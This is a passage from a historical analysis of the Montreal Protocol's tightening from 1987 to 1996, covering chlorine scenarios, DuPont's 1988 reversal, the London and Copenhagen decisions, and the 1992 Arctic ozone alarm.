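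|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs and halons at 1985 production | 9.2 | Loss of 1–4% in the tropics and 8–12% at high latitudes in late winter |
| 50% cut by 2000 | 7.2 | Loss of 1.5–3% in the tropics and 5–8% at high latitudes in late winter |
| 95% cut by 2000 | 5.4 | Little change in the tropics, loss of 2–4% at middle latitudes |
| 95% cut, with carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform frozen | 3.6 | Little change in the tropics, loss of up to 4% at high latitudes |
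| Complete end by 2000 to all of these chemicals and HCFC-22 | 1.9 | Not modelled, but ozone would probably increase |

Carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform are solvents that contain chlorine. HCFC-22 is one of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the closest substitutes for CFCs. HCFCs contain hydrogen, so reactions in the lower atmosphere destroy most of what is released before it reaches the stratosphere. By the assessment's estimate, a tonne of HCFC-22 destroys about a twentieth as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11.

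The 95 per cent cut looked adequate by the old test. Models projected almost no change in tropical ozone and a loss of a few per cent at middle latitudes over 80 years. They may have overestimated the loss because they left out carbon dioxide, which cools the stratosphere and slows the destruction of ozone. The one model that included carbon dioxide for this policy showed ozone increasing by up to 2 per cent at most latitudes.

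The same cut failed the new test badly. A chlorine loading of 5.4 ppbv is 1.8 times the 1989 level and more than two and a half times the level at which the hole had appeared. The hole would still have been opening every spring in 2060. Of the five policies, only the complete phase-out brought chlorine down to the necessary range.

Chlorine could rise after a 95 per cent cut in CFCs because other gases kept accumulating. In that scenario, carbon tetrachloride increases by about 1 part per trillion a year and methyl chloroform by about 4. Carbon tetrachloride has four chlorine atoms per molecule and methyl chloroform has three, so together they add 1 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 16 parts per trillion of chlorine a year. Over the 75 years from 1985 to 2060, they add 1.2 ppbv, or two-thirds of the gap between 5.4 and 3.6 ppbv. The rest comes mainly from HCFC-22, which replaces half of the lost CFCs in one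 scenario and none in the other.

The modelled ozone losses in these two scenarios are almost the same, so modelled ozone alone gave negotiators little reason to care about the two solvents. The chlorine levels made it necessary to add the solvents to the treaty.

Delay also mattered more under the new test, because CFCs stay in the air for a long time. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which combined the findings of the four expert panels for negotiators, gives the rule of thumb that each further year of CFC emissions at the current rate would postpone the return to 2 ppbv by about five years.

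Governments could have aimed only to hold chlorine at its 1989 level, which would have left the hole in place but prevented much further damage elsewhere. According to the same draft, even that required phasing out CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Closing the hole also required acting quickly and limiting the HCFCs that replaced CFCs.

### DuPont changes its mind

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, promised in 1975 to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. In February 1988 three US senators asked it to stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. *Du Pont*, a campaign paper hostile to the company, quotes his letter, in which he stood by the 1975 promise but wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission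 reductions". He added that nobody had measured how much CFCs contributed to any observed change in ozone.

The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March. Mack McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, was the panel's only member from industry. He and his colleague Joe Steed immediately advised the head of the CFC division that production would have to end almost completely. Senior managers agreed within days, and the company's policy statement is dated 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's refusal.

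DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, are sceptical of this explanation. The American ban on CFC aerosols had left producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes for CFC-11 and CFC-12 to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and money to make them. But the substitutes would have no market unless governments restricted cheap CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont had in effect chosen its direction in 1986, and that the panel's report only made it move faster.

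Commercial interest cannot explain the timing, since DuPont's prospects were the same on 4 March as on 24 March. In 1987 the company still argued that the science justified a limit on CFCs but no immediate reduction, and it wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. Its interest in substitutes made a phase-out bearable, as did the small size of its CFC business, which Falkner puts at about 2 per cent of revenue in 1987. In March the evidence changed, which made stricter regulation more likely. The company's vice-president for external affairs also argued that rivals would announce their withdrawal first if DuPont hesitated, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit.

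The dates also show that the hole alone had not been enough to move DuPont. The aircraft measurements over Antarctica had been public since the autumn of 1987, and a scientific conference had confirmed them in November, but Heckert still refused the senators. The panel's main new finding in March was that ozone was also falling over North America and Europe, which Maxwell and Briscoe consider the more important part of its report. But the panel also gave an authoritative verdict on the cause of the hole, the kind of finding Heckert had said was missing.

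The decision carried some risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported two days later that substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away. One promising replacement for an electronics solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Makers of refrigerators and cars, whose products depended on CFCs, worried about supplies. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that two other American producers, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, also said they would leave the business. The producers' own plans to stop made it much harder to call a phase-out unrealistic.

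### Washington, Europe and Helsinki

The American government followed within six months. In August 1988 the EPA issued rules that put the treaty's 50 per cent cut into domestic law, using permits that companies could trade, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. In late September Lee Thomas called for a complete phase-out and said that countries must go beyond the treaty. He cited the Trends Panel's finding, from ground-based instruments, that the ozone loss exceeded the models' predictions, the Los Angeles Times reported. His stated reason was the measured loss at lower latitudes, which was also the likely trigger at DuPont.

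The European Community was slower at first, taking over a year to turn the 1987 treaty into its own law. Falkner attributes its later shift largely to West Germany. Greenpeace and other groups had campaigned against Hoechst, the country's largest CFC producer, since late 1987. In December 1988 a parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut, and Hoechst announced that it supported an eventual phase-out. CFCs brought in only about 0.5 per cent of its turnover, hardly worth the bad publicity.

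West Germany then pressed the rest of the Community for a 95 per cent cut by 1995. The European Commission proposed a phase-out by 1997, while France, Britain and Spain preferred 2000. In March 1989 the Community decided to end the five CFCs by 2000 and to seek a worldwide phase-out from 1997. A day later President George Bush announced that the United States would also end them by 2000, "provided that safe substitutes are available".

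Falkner gives Hoechst's strategy much of the credit for the Community's decision, but Hoechst did not announce its target of ending production by 1995 until April 1989, a month after the decision. Only its December declaration could have influenced the Community, and by then public campaigns and the German parliament were pushing the same way.

The main industrial countries had therefore already accepted a phase-out in principle when the treaty's parties first met, in Helsinki from 2 to 5 May 1989. The meeting produced a non-binding declaration. Its most important new element concerned developing countries, which had opposed a faster timetable in March because of the cost of substitutes and the remaining scientific uncertainty. According to the Multilateral Fund, which later paid for much of this help, the parties promised them knowledge, money, training and technology.

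### Whether industry could manage without CFCs

Governments had agreed on a direction before they knew whether it was practical. The technology panel, one of four that the treaty required, was the first to assess this systematically, in the summer of 1989. Its 110 experts came from 22 countries and included people from the industries that used CFCs. They based their report on five detailed studies of particular uses.

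| Use | What the panel thought possible |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning (25% of CFC use) | Alternatives for many new designs already, but up to 15–20 years to replace all existing equipment |
| Foams (25%) | A cut of 60–70% by 1993 and a virtual phase-out by 1995, largely dependent on new HCFCs |
| Cleaning with CFC-113, mainly in electronics (16%) | A phase-out by 2000, using water, other solvents or processes that need no cleaning |
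| Aerosols | A phase-out with existing alternatives, except for some medical products |
| Halons for fighting fires | A cut of 50–60% by 1997, with no equivalent substitute in sight |

The panel judged that countries could cut the five CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000. Most of the remainder would go into old refrigerators and car air conditioners, a use that would end within another five to ten years. The draft synthesis therefore calls a "virtual phase-out" of these CFCs by 2000 technically feasible, and reaches the same conclusion for methyl chloroform and emissions of carbon tetrachloride. The experts expected HCFCs to take up to 30 per cent of the former CFC market and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine, about 10 per cent. Other products and processes would cover the remaining 60 per cent.

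The estimate depended on chemicals that had not passed all their safety tests. Companies had begun building factories to make them after encouraging early results, but final toxicity results were at least two years away. Halons were harder to phase out, because beyond a cut of 60 to 80 per cent, governments would have to choose between damage to the ozone layer and a greater risk of fire.

The economics panel expected the first 50 per cent cut in CFCs to cost little or nothing, because it would come from aerosols, soft foams and less wasteful cleaning. Later cuts would cost more, and how much would depend on how well the substitutes worked. The panel could not reliably estimate the benefits but had no doubt that they far exceeded the costs. A deadline of 2000 allowed about ten years, and the panel warned that a much shorter transition would force companies to scrap equipment early and rush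 into poorer technology.

Two years before, the EPA had thought that companies could cheaply cut their CFC use by at most 30 per cent with existing methods. By 1989 the experts saw ways to cut it by well over 50 per cent without new chemicals. Part of this progress came from the treaty, which had given companies a reason to look for ways to cut CFCs. Producers began testing substitutes together in late 1987 and early 1988, and DuPont spent more than $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and Petroferm announced that a product of natural origin could clean circuit boards, a use for which the electronics industry had called CFCs essential.

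Falkner argues that such corporate decisions shaped what governments considered possible. The aerosol industry supports his case. After some firms began advertising "ozone friendly" products, European manufacturers switched to hydrocarbons within about two years of the treaty, which made deeper cuts easier for their governments to accept. Refrigeration had the opposite effect. Its manufacturers waited for the chemical companies to supply a replacement, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

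Substitutes for CFCs were not ready when the ozone warning came. DuPont had stopped work on them by 1985, and in March 1988 its staff estimated that the main ones were at least five years away. The moderate treaty of 1987 helped to create the substitutes that a stricter treaty would need.

### What London decided

The second meeting of the parties opened on 27 June 1990 at the London headquarters of the International Maritime Organization. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), 54 parties attended, along with 42 countries that had not joined the treaty. Industrial countries still disagreed, mostly about dates. The European Community, which had resisted deep cuts in 1987, now wanted to go faster than the United States and Japan.

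The parties tightened the controls on the original eight chemicals through adjustments, set out in UNEP's *Annex I* (1990), and added twelve chemicals through an amendment. The new limits applied to production as well as consumption.

| Chemicals | Base year | Permitted level, as share of base year |
|---|---|---|
| The five CFCs of 1987 | 1986 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 |
| The three halons of 1987 | 1986 | 100% from 1992, 50% from 1995, none from 2000 except for essential uses |
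| Ten other CFCs (new) | 1989 | 80% from 1993, 15% from 1997, none from 2000 |
| Carbon tetrachloride (new) | 1989 | 15% from 1995, none from 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform (new) | 1989 | 100% from 1993, 70% from 1995, 30% from 2000, none from 2005 |

Developed countries could exceed the production limits by 10 to 15 per cent of their base-year production to supply the basic needs of developing countries.

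The parties did not put binding limits on HCFCs. The amendment required countries to report how much they made and traded, and a separate resolution asked them to use HCFCs only where nothing better was available. The resolution called for replacing them by 2020 if possible and by 2040 at the latest. Chemical companies had argued that nobody would invest in HCFCs if a ban was near, and that users would then keep CFCs for longer. Falkner reports that governments on both sides of the Atlantic largely accepted this argument.

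The dispute over CFC dates mattered more than the gap between 1997 and 2000 suggests. Two days before the meeting, a British minister told Parliament in a written answer that the Community wanted to halve CFC use by 1991–92, cut it by 85 per cent by 1995–96 and end it by 1997, or at least before 2000 (Hansard, 1990). If those steps had begun in January 1992, 1996 and 1997, the Community's plan would have allowed 4 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 2.15 years' worth of CFC use at the 1986 level from 1992 onwards. The London schedule allowed 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.15 = 4.45 years' worth.

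The difference is 2.3 years of use at the 1986 level. By the rule of thumb in UNEP's draft synthesis, this would delay the closing of the hole by about 11 or 12 years. Most of the delay comes from the later start of the cuts, and only about two years of it from the use permitted between 1997 and 2000. The calculation uses the permitted maximums, so companies that cut faster than required would reduce the difference. It also assumes that use leads to immediate emission.

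The final text was stricter on methyl chloroform than the Community's position, which had asked only for a 50 per cent cut by 2000. Producers had lobbied to keep the solvent out of the treaty, but the technology panel's findings and the electronics industry's success in replacing solvents had weakened their case.

### Paying developing countries to join

A treaty meant to close the hole needed more members than one meant to slow the loss of ozone. Mostafa Tolba of UNEP told the London meeting that two countries still outside the treaty, evidently China and India, contained more than a third of humanity. If they had about 1.8 billion people between them, the 1987 treaty's allowance of 0.3 kilograms per person would have come to 540,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world use in the late 1980s.

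This was an upper limit, and the technology panel expected much less. It estimated that in 2000 new household refrigerators in developing countries, including China and India, would need CFCs equal to less than 2 per cent of world use in 1986. But even moderate use would keep chlorine high. According to the draft synthesis, almost any gap in participation would make it practically impossible to bring chlorine below the 1989 level.

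Developing countries had little reason to accept the cost on the same terms as industrial countries, which used more than 80 per cent of CFCs. In London, one developing country complained that limits on national industry had already forced it to turn investors away. Others pointed to their debts, and two large food producers said they depended heavily on refrigeration.

The solution was the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries agreed to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of doing without the controlled chemicals. These costs could include converting a factory, buying patents, retraining workers or replacing equipment early. The fund began on 1 January 1991 with $160 million for three years, which could rise by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Contributions followed the United Nations budget scale, with no country paying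 more than a quarter of the total. The American share was therefore $13.3 million a year out of $53.3 million.

Control of the money was as important as the amount. An executive committee of seven developing and seven industrial countries ran the fund. Without consensus, decisions needed a two-thirds majority that included a majority of each group, so neither group could set conditions or award money without support from the other. UNEP, the UN Development Programme and the World Bank carried out the fund's work.

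The amended treaty also tied the duties of developing countries to the promised help. A country that could not comply because money or technology had not arrived could notify the secretariat. The other parties then had to decide what to do, and in the meantime could not start the treaty's non-compliance procedure against it.

Technology transfer was harder to settle than funding. The parties promised to transfer substitutes under "fair and most favourable conditions", but, as Maxwell and Briscoe note, they rejected compulsory licensing, so companies such as DuPont kept control of their inventions. The Indian and Chinese delegates still said at the end of the meeting that they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. One major donor insisted that the fund should set no precedent for other environmental problems.

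### Why governments went so far

The official record of the London meeting shows the reasons delegates gave in public. According to UNEP's summary of her speech, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said that the existing targets were too weak "in view of the damage that had already been done". She also mentioned growing sales of ozone-friendly products and industry's progress with substitutes. Tolba told delegates that the Antarctic hole would take 80 years to close even if all production stopped at once. He and others added that CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases.

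Delegates spoke of the hole and the northern losses together, and sometimes claimed more than the science supported. G.O.P. Obasi, the head of the World Meteorological Organization, said that the 1989 assessment had established beyond doubt a decline over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. The assessment itself describes the ground instruments as inadequate for measuring change in the southern hemisphere outside Antarctica. Delegates generally agreed that the ozone layer was also in danger over the Arctic, although scientists in 1989 had found chemistry there that could destroy ozone but no clear loss. The hole probably made such claims easier to believe, because it showed what that chemistry could do.

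The northern losses might have led to a phase-out even without the hole. They were two to three times as large as the models predicted. If the models were wrong by the same factor about the future, the middle latitudes would lose 4 to 12 per cent of their ozone under the 95 per cent cut, instead of 2 to 4 per cent. That would have been a strong argument for going further. But the case against chlorine would have been weaker without the Antarctic measurements, and the northern losses gave no obvious figure for a safe level of chlorine. The hole gave one, and that figure showed why the treaty had to cover more chemicals and more countries.

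Falkner gives more weight to companies and calls DuPont's March 1988 announcement the key event. He is right that governments were unlikely to ban CFCs without some prospect of replacing them. But DuPont acted nine days after the Trends Panel reported, and the experts who found a phase-out feasible were doing a job the treaty had created. Falkner also quotes Litfin, who attributes the treaty revisions mainly to the unprecedented ozone losses and rapid progress with alternatives. Her account fits the order of events better, because new evidence repeatedly came before companies found that they could adapt.

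Commercial interest is easier to see in the details than in the decision to phase out CFCs. Hoechst was ready for an early date, but DuPont doubted that industry could finish by 1997, and the American government held out for 2000. Many governments were unhappy with the result. A group of them declared in London that they would end their own CFC use by 1997 at the latest, citing severe ozone loss in both hemispheres. The European Commission joined them, saying it had reluctantly accepted a schedule that did not protect the ozone layer well enough.

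The producers' greatest success was on HCFCs, where the agreement fell short of the new test. The draft synthesis includes two scenarios in which countries phase out CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. If HCFCs with an average ozone-depleting potential of 0.05 replaced half of the CFCs, chlorine would be about 3.5 ppbv in 2050 and stay there for the rest of the century, and the hole would remain. If HCFCs with an average potential of 0.02 replaced only a fifth, chlorine would fall below 2 ppbv some time after 2100. The London parties had banned the chemicals that opened the hole, but whether it would close still depended on a non-binding resolution on HCFCs.

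## The Arctic alarm of 1992 and the Copenhagen decisions

In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the populated north. None did. That November, less than two and a half years after the London meeting, governments brought the end of CFC production forward again, from 2000 to 1996. Critics later argued that a scare had produced the faster phase-out.

A warning of an ozone hole can be reasonable even if no hole forms. Someone who correctly puts the chance at 30 per cent each winter will see no hole in about seven winters out of ten. The warning is justified if the evidence at the time supports the risk it describes.

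### What the scientists had found

NASA launched the Upper Atmosphere Research Satellite in September 1991. One of its instruments could map chlorine monoxide (ClO), the gas central to ozone destruction over Antarctica, across much of the globe every day. In *UARS Shows High Ozone Depletion Over Populated Area* (1992), NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported ClO levels of about 1 ppbv on 11 January over Scandinavia, northern Eurasia and the cities of London, Moscow and Amsterdam. Levels inside the Antarctic ozone hole were roughly the same.

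Meanwhile, an ER-2 and a DC-8, the types of plane that had studied the Antarctic hole in 1987, were flying from Maine and Alaska. On 20 January the Arctic vortex dipped as far south as Bangor, Maine, and the ER-2 measured 1.5 ppbv of ClO. That was about 50 per cent more than anyone had recorded over Antarctica, according to a Washington Post report in the Roanoke Times (1992). The air also held unusually little nitrogen oxide, which normally helps return chlorine to its inactive forms.

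Michael Kurylo, who managed the airborne studies for NASA, said that these conditions could destroy 1 or 2 per cent of the ozone a day for brief periods. The scientists said that parts of the Northern Hemisphere could lose 30 to 40 per cent if the weather allowed it. At those rates, such a loss would take from 18 days (30 per cent lost at 2 per cent a day) to 51 days (40 per cent lost at 1 per cent a day) of active chlorine in sunlight. Northern winds cross alternating land and sea, which disturbs the vortex, and it often breaks up before the Sun returns.

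JPL said that a hole would form only if ClO stayed high for long enough. But James Anderson, the Harvard chemist who led the airborne science, said in Time's *The Ozone Vanishes and Not Just Over the South Pole* (1992) that even if no hole appeared that spring, one would almost certainly appear within the next few years. The article opened less cautiously, telling readers that "the threat is here and now". None of these accounts gives a probability for a hole in 1992, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether the scientists overstated the risk.

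According to the overview *Airborne arctic stratospheric expedition II*, one of the expedition's two main questions was whether the Arctic vortex would lose significant ozone in the next ten years.

### Eight days in February

The scientists announced their findings on Monday 3 February. They had planned to finish the analysis in late March, but found the results too alarming to hold back. Other governments reacted within days. A Danish official asked people on television not to panic, but to wear hats and sunscreen. The German environment minister called on other countries to match Germany's pledge to stop CFC production by 1995. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an activist newsletter, Environment Canada recommended keeping children indoors all spring, then softened this advice to "normal prudence" within a week.

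On Thursday 6 February the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for an amendment by Senator Al Gore that called for a faster phase-out. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Hasten Chemical Ban to Help Ozone* reported that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had adopted a similar measure in 1991, but that the administration's opposition had kept it from a full Senate vote. Gore said there was now "the prospect of a hole over Kennebunkport", the town in Maine where President Bush had a holiday home. The same day, officials told reporters they were considering a 1995 deadline.

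On 11 February, Bush announced that the United States would end production of the main CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 31 December 1995, with limited exceptions for essential uses and for servicing existing equipment. According to the White House (1992), he also asked American producers to cut output to half of the 1986 level by the end of 1992 and promised to re-examine the schedule for HCFCs. He needed no new law, because the Clean Air Act of 1990 allowed the government to speed up the phase-out.

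He had resisted earlier demands to use that power. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Speeds Plan to Avert Ozone Harm* reported that the announcement came the night before he formally declared his candidacy for re-election, and that his strategists expected the environment to matter in the campaign. The chairman of Allied-Signal, a CFC producer, called the plan "responsible and achievable". Time reported that the large producers already had substitutes, so most of the burden would fall on makers of refrigerators and air conditioners.

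### A short winter

The Arctic stratosphere had begun to warm before scientists raised the alarm. In the American Institute of Physics' *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992), Barbara Goss Levi reports that the cold ended in the second half of January. The polar clouds disappeared and chlorine monoxide (ClO) fell. Temperatures had been low enough for these clouds on and off over 39 days, compared with 68 in an average winter. No Arctic ozone hole formed that spring.

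The north did lose ozone, however. Arctic ozone normally rises in winter as air flows in from elsewhere, so the scientists compared it with nitrous oxide and CFC-11, which travel in the same air. They found a loss of about 20 per cent at 16 to 17 kilometres. The yearly peak in ozone over the Northern Hemisphere was 10 to 15 per cent lower than in previous years, and the winter average was the lowest in the 13-year satellite record. Over northern Europe, Russia and Canada, ozone was 12 per cent below the seasonal average, according to World Meteorological Organization figures in Down To Earth's *Ozone layer drops to lowest recorded level* (1992).

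The warning was therefore justified as a statement about Arctic winters, because the January readings were correct and showed that the northern stratosphere held enough active chlorine for heavy losses if the cold lasted. But it was hasty as a forecast for that spring, because the warming had already started and a few more weeks of data would have made this clear. Waiting would also have done little harm. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere, and Sherwood Rowland told the Los Angeles Times (1992) in October that the current losses came from gases released in 1987 and 1988. Nothing governments did in February could have changed that spring's ozone. An early announcement could only help people protect themselves from the Sun.

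In 1993 the Arctic stayed cold through February and ClO remained high into early March, but the satellite team saw no obvious hole, according to JPL's *Ozone Destroying Chlorine Exist Longer This Year Than Last* (1993). In January 1995 ozone over parts of Siberia dropped by 25 per cent, and for a few days by 40 per cent, as Discover's *North Hole* reports. In 2011 the Arctic lost about half as much ozone as Antarctica, which Live Science's *Cause of Odd Arctic Ozone 'Hole' Found* says was still too little to count as a hole. Anderson's prediction of a hole within a few years failed on that strict definition, but the expedition's more modest conclusion, that a colder winter would very likely bring heavier losses, held up.

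### The evidence from 1991

The case for a faster phase-out was already strong before the January flights. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1991) reported, for the first time, significant ozone losses in spring and summer outside the tropics in both hemispheres. The changes below are in per cent per decade from 1979 to 1991.

| Season | Satellite, 45° south | Satellite, 45° north | Ground stations, 26–64° north |
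|---|---|---|---|
| December–March | −5.2 | −5.6 | −4.7 |
| May–August | −6.2 | −2.9 | −3.3 |
| September–November | −4.4 | −1.7 | −1.2 |

The two northern autumn figures are smaller than their margins of error, but the summer figures are not. Summer losses mattered most for health because the Sun is strong then and people are outdoors.

The scientists attributed the losses largely to chlorine and bromine, though with less confidence than over Antarctica. Models with only gas reactions could not reproduce the losses, but adding reactions on the sulphate droplets found throughout the lower stratosphere reproduced most of the northern summer loss and about half of the winter loss. Even if every country obeyed the London terms, chlorine would keep rising until about 2000, and the middle latitudes would lose about as much ozone in the 1990s as in the 1980s. The assessment mentions "the possibility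 of incurring widespread losses in the Arctic", so the treaty's advisers already knew of the danger announced in February.

UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991), by the chairs of the expert panels, projected that a lasting 10 per cent loss of ozone would raise the incidence of non-melanoma skin cancers by 26 per cent, and that each 1 per cent loss would cause 100,000 to 150,000 more cases of blindness from cataracts. The EPA had estimated in 1991 that thinning over the middle latitudes could cause 200,000 more deaths from skin cancer in 50 years, which had prompted the Foreign Relations Committee's resolution. The Los Angeles Times' wording leaves it unclear whether the EPA's figure was for the United States or the world.

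Industry was also cutting CFCs faster than the treaty required. The treaty still allowed the full 1986 amount, but world CFC use had fallen 40 per cent below that level, and the White House said American production was down 42 per cent. Stephen Andersen of the EPA, who co-chaired the technology panel, told a Senate subcommittee in November 1991 that developed countries could stop making CFCs and halons by 1997 or earlier. He would not say whether the EPA favoured doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals Down 40%, U.N. Study Says* (1991). In June 1991 the treaty's parties had asked for a study of an earlier phase-out, "for example by 1997", and they had already scheduled a review of the controls for Copenhagen in November 1992.

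### What Copenhagen decided

The parties met from 23 to 25 November 1992. The dates below are for developed countries, and all the phase-outs begin on 1 January of the year given. The dates come from UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992), *Adjustments to Articles 2C, 2D and 2E agreed at the Fourth Meeting* and *The Copenhagen Amendment* (1992).

| Chemicals | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
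|---|---|---|
| The five CFCs of 1987 | None from 2000 | 25% of 1986 level from 1994, none from 1996 |
| The three halons of 1987 | None from 2000 | None from 1994 |
| Ten other CFCs | None from 2000 | 25% of 1989 level from 1994, none from 1996 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | None from 2000 | 15% of 1989 level from 1995, none from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | None from 2005 | 50% of 1989 level from 1994, none from 1996 |
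| HCFCs | Non-binding resolution: replace by 2020 if possible, by 2040 at the latest | Cap from 1996, cuts from 2004, 0.5% of the cap from 2020, none from 2030 |
| Hydrobromofluorocarbons | No control | None from 1996 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | No control | Freeze at 1991 level from 1995, except for quarantine and pre-shipment uses |

The treaty text in UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) set a 2005 phase-out date for methyl chloroform. A later EPA page also gives 2005, but the EPA's press release of 25 November 1992, *Accelerated Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, gives 2000. Copenhagen brought the phase-out of this solvent forward by nine years, more than for any other chemical with a binding date. Here too the parties were following a plan, because the London text required them to consider a faster schedule in 1992.

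The new dates for chemicals already under control were adjustments and did not need ratification, but the limits on HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons and methyl bromide were an amendment and did. Developing countries got no new dates because the parties had postponed that decision until after a review of those countries' situation, due by 1995.

The HCFC cap was looser than it looks. From 1996 a country could use as much HCFC as it had in 1989, plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption. Because HCFC-22 has an ozone-depleting potential of only 0.055, the 3.1 per cent allowed about 56 tonnes of it (3.1 ÷ 0.055) for every 100 tonnes of CFC-11 or CFC-12 that the country had used. But Copenhagen also made the end date for HCFCs binding, which the London resolution had not done. The panels projected that under the London terms chlorine would fall back to 2 ppbv, about the level at which the hole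 had appeared, in 2066. Ending the controlled chemicals earlier, on a schedule close to Copenhagen's, would bring this forward to 2059, and limits on HCFCs similar to those agreed would bring it forward again, to 2052.

The Arctic alarm probably determined when the United States acted, since a measure the administration had blocked in 1991 passed the Senate unanimously three days after the announcement, and Bush acted five days later. Its influence on the Copenhagen decisions is harder to see. The expedition had reported at the end of April that the Arctic had escaped, so delegates knew the forecast had failed seven months before they voted. Germany's pledge and the experts' findings also came before the alarm.

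The alarm may therefore explain, at most, the step from 1997, the date the parties had asked the experts to study, to 1996. The panels calculated that moving the London schedule forward by three years would lower peak chlorine by 0.2 ppbv and cut cumulative exposure to chlorine above 3 ppbv by 34 per cent. If each year contributed equally, the step to 1996 would lower the peak by about 0.07 ppbv and cumulative exposure by about 11 per cent.

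### The backlash

Press criticism began within months. In "The Hole Story", a 1992 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Ronald Bailey quoted an unnamed NASA scientist as saying that the agency "really jumped the gun". Bailey suggested that NASA had wanted to protect its climate research budget, which was due to double, and that activists had wanted to push Bush towards the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that June. The expedition's final results, however, confirmed the ClO readings.

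David Hofmann, who had argued against the circulation theory of the Antarctic hole and now worked at NOAA, made a more serious criticism. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 had filled the stratosphere with sulphur particles, and he could not understand why NASA had not said that the year might be exceptional. But the scientists had mentioned the volcano on 3 February as a partial cause. According to Levi, they later found no sign that the eruption had much effect on the Arctic, where polar clouds activated chlorine much faster than the volcanic particles did. Its effect outside the Arctic was uncertain and possibly large.

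Bailey also argued that a northern hole would come in February or early March, when sunlight is weak and people are indoors or well covered. This is a good argument against panic over an Arctic hole, but it does not apply to the summer ozone losses reported in the 1991 assessment. He accepted that phasing out CFCs made sense, and objected only to moving the deadline.

On 20 September 1995, three months before the American deadline, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the science behind the phase-out (American Institute of Physics, *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout*, 1995). Tom DeLay, one of the Republican leaders in the House, and John Doolittle had introduced bills to slow or cancel the phase-out. They and the chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, charged that the 1992 press release had caused the faster schedule and that it rested on scare tactics. Fred Singer, a prominent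 sceptic, called it deplorable that "policy is being made by press release".

Robert Watson, by then a White House science official, replied that the release had contained no error and that scientists around the world were unlikely to be swayed by a media event. He was defending his own work, since he had co-chaired the assessments. The dates support him better on Copenhagen than on Washington. Kevin Fay, who spoke for an industry alliance of 250 members that might have been expected to welcome a delay, testified that companies had once believed research would disprove the theory but had changed their minds after taking part in the 1986 assessment.

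### Why the phase-out held

The alarm gave opponents an argument they were still using three years later. It may also have raised the cost of the phase-out. The technology panel thought that moving the CFC phase-out from 2000 to 1997 could cost several billion dollars, mostly because owners would have to replace or convert refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment early. It thought a still earlier date would cost disproportionately more. If the alarm brought the date forward to 1996, it accounts for part of that extra cost, along with the benefit of lower chlorine.

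But the policy did not depend on the forecast, because the summer losses, the Antarctic hole and the projections of rising chlorine still justified it after the Arctic hole failed to appear. The swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, by contrast, lost its justification when the expected pandemic did not come. NOAA's copy of the 1994 assessment also reports record low global ozone over the previous two years. The Pinatubo eruption, which critics had used against the warning, probably contributed to these lows and so helped to keep concern alive.

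By 1995, companies had also spent years preparing for the deadline. Those that had built factories for substitutes would have lost out if cheap CFCs had returned. If the United States had reversed course, it would also have broken the treaty, since the Copenhagen adjustments bound it whether or not Congress agreed with them.

The bills did not stop the phase-out. On 7 December 1995, less than three months after the hearing, the parties adopted further adjustments in Vienna, according to the official notice, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* (1996). One of them cut methyl bromide to 75 per cent of the 1991 level from 2001, with further steps to follow (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

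## How much damage was fixed before the warning worked

By 1996, when developed countries stopped making CFCs apart from exempt uses, the atmosphere already held enough chlorine to reopen the Antarctic hole every spring for about seventy more years. The warning came too late to prevent that damage, though it may have come early enough to protect the rest of the world.

### Why the loss gave so little notice

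Chlorine in the air more than tripled, from its natural level of 0.6 ppbv to about 2 ppbv, before October ozone at Halley changed noticeably. The ozone layer there then thinned by about a third in less than ten years.

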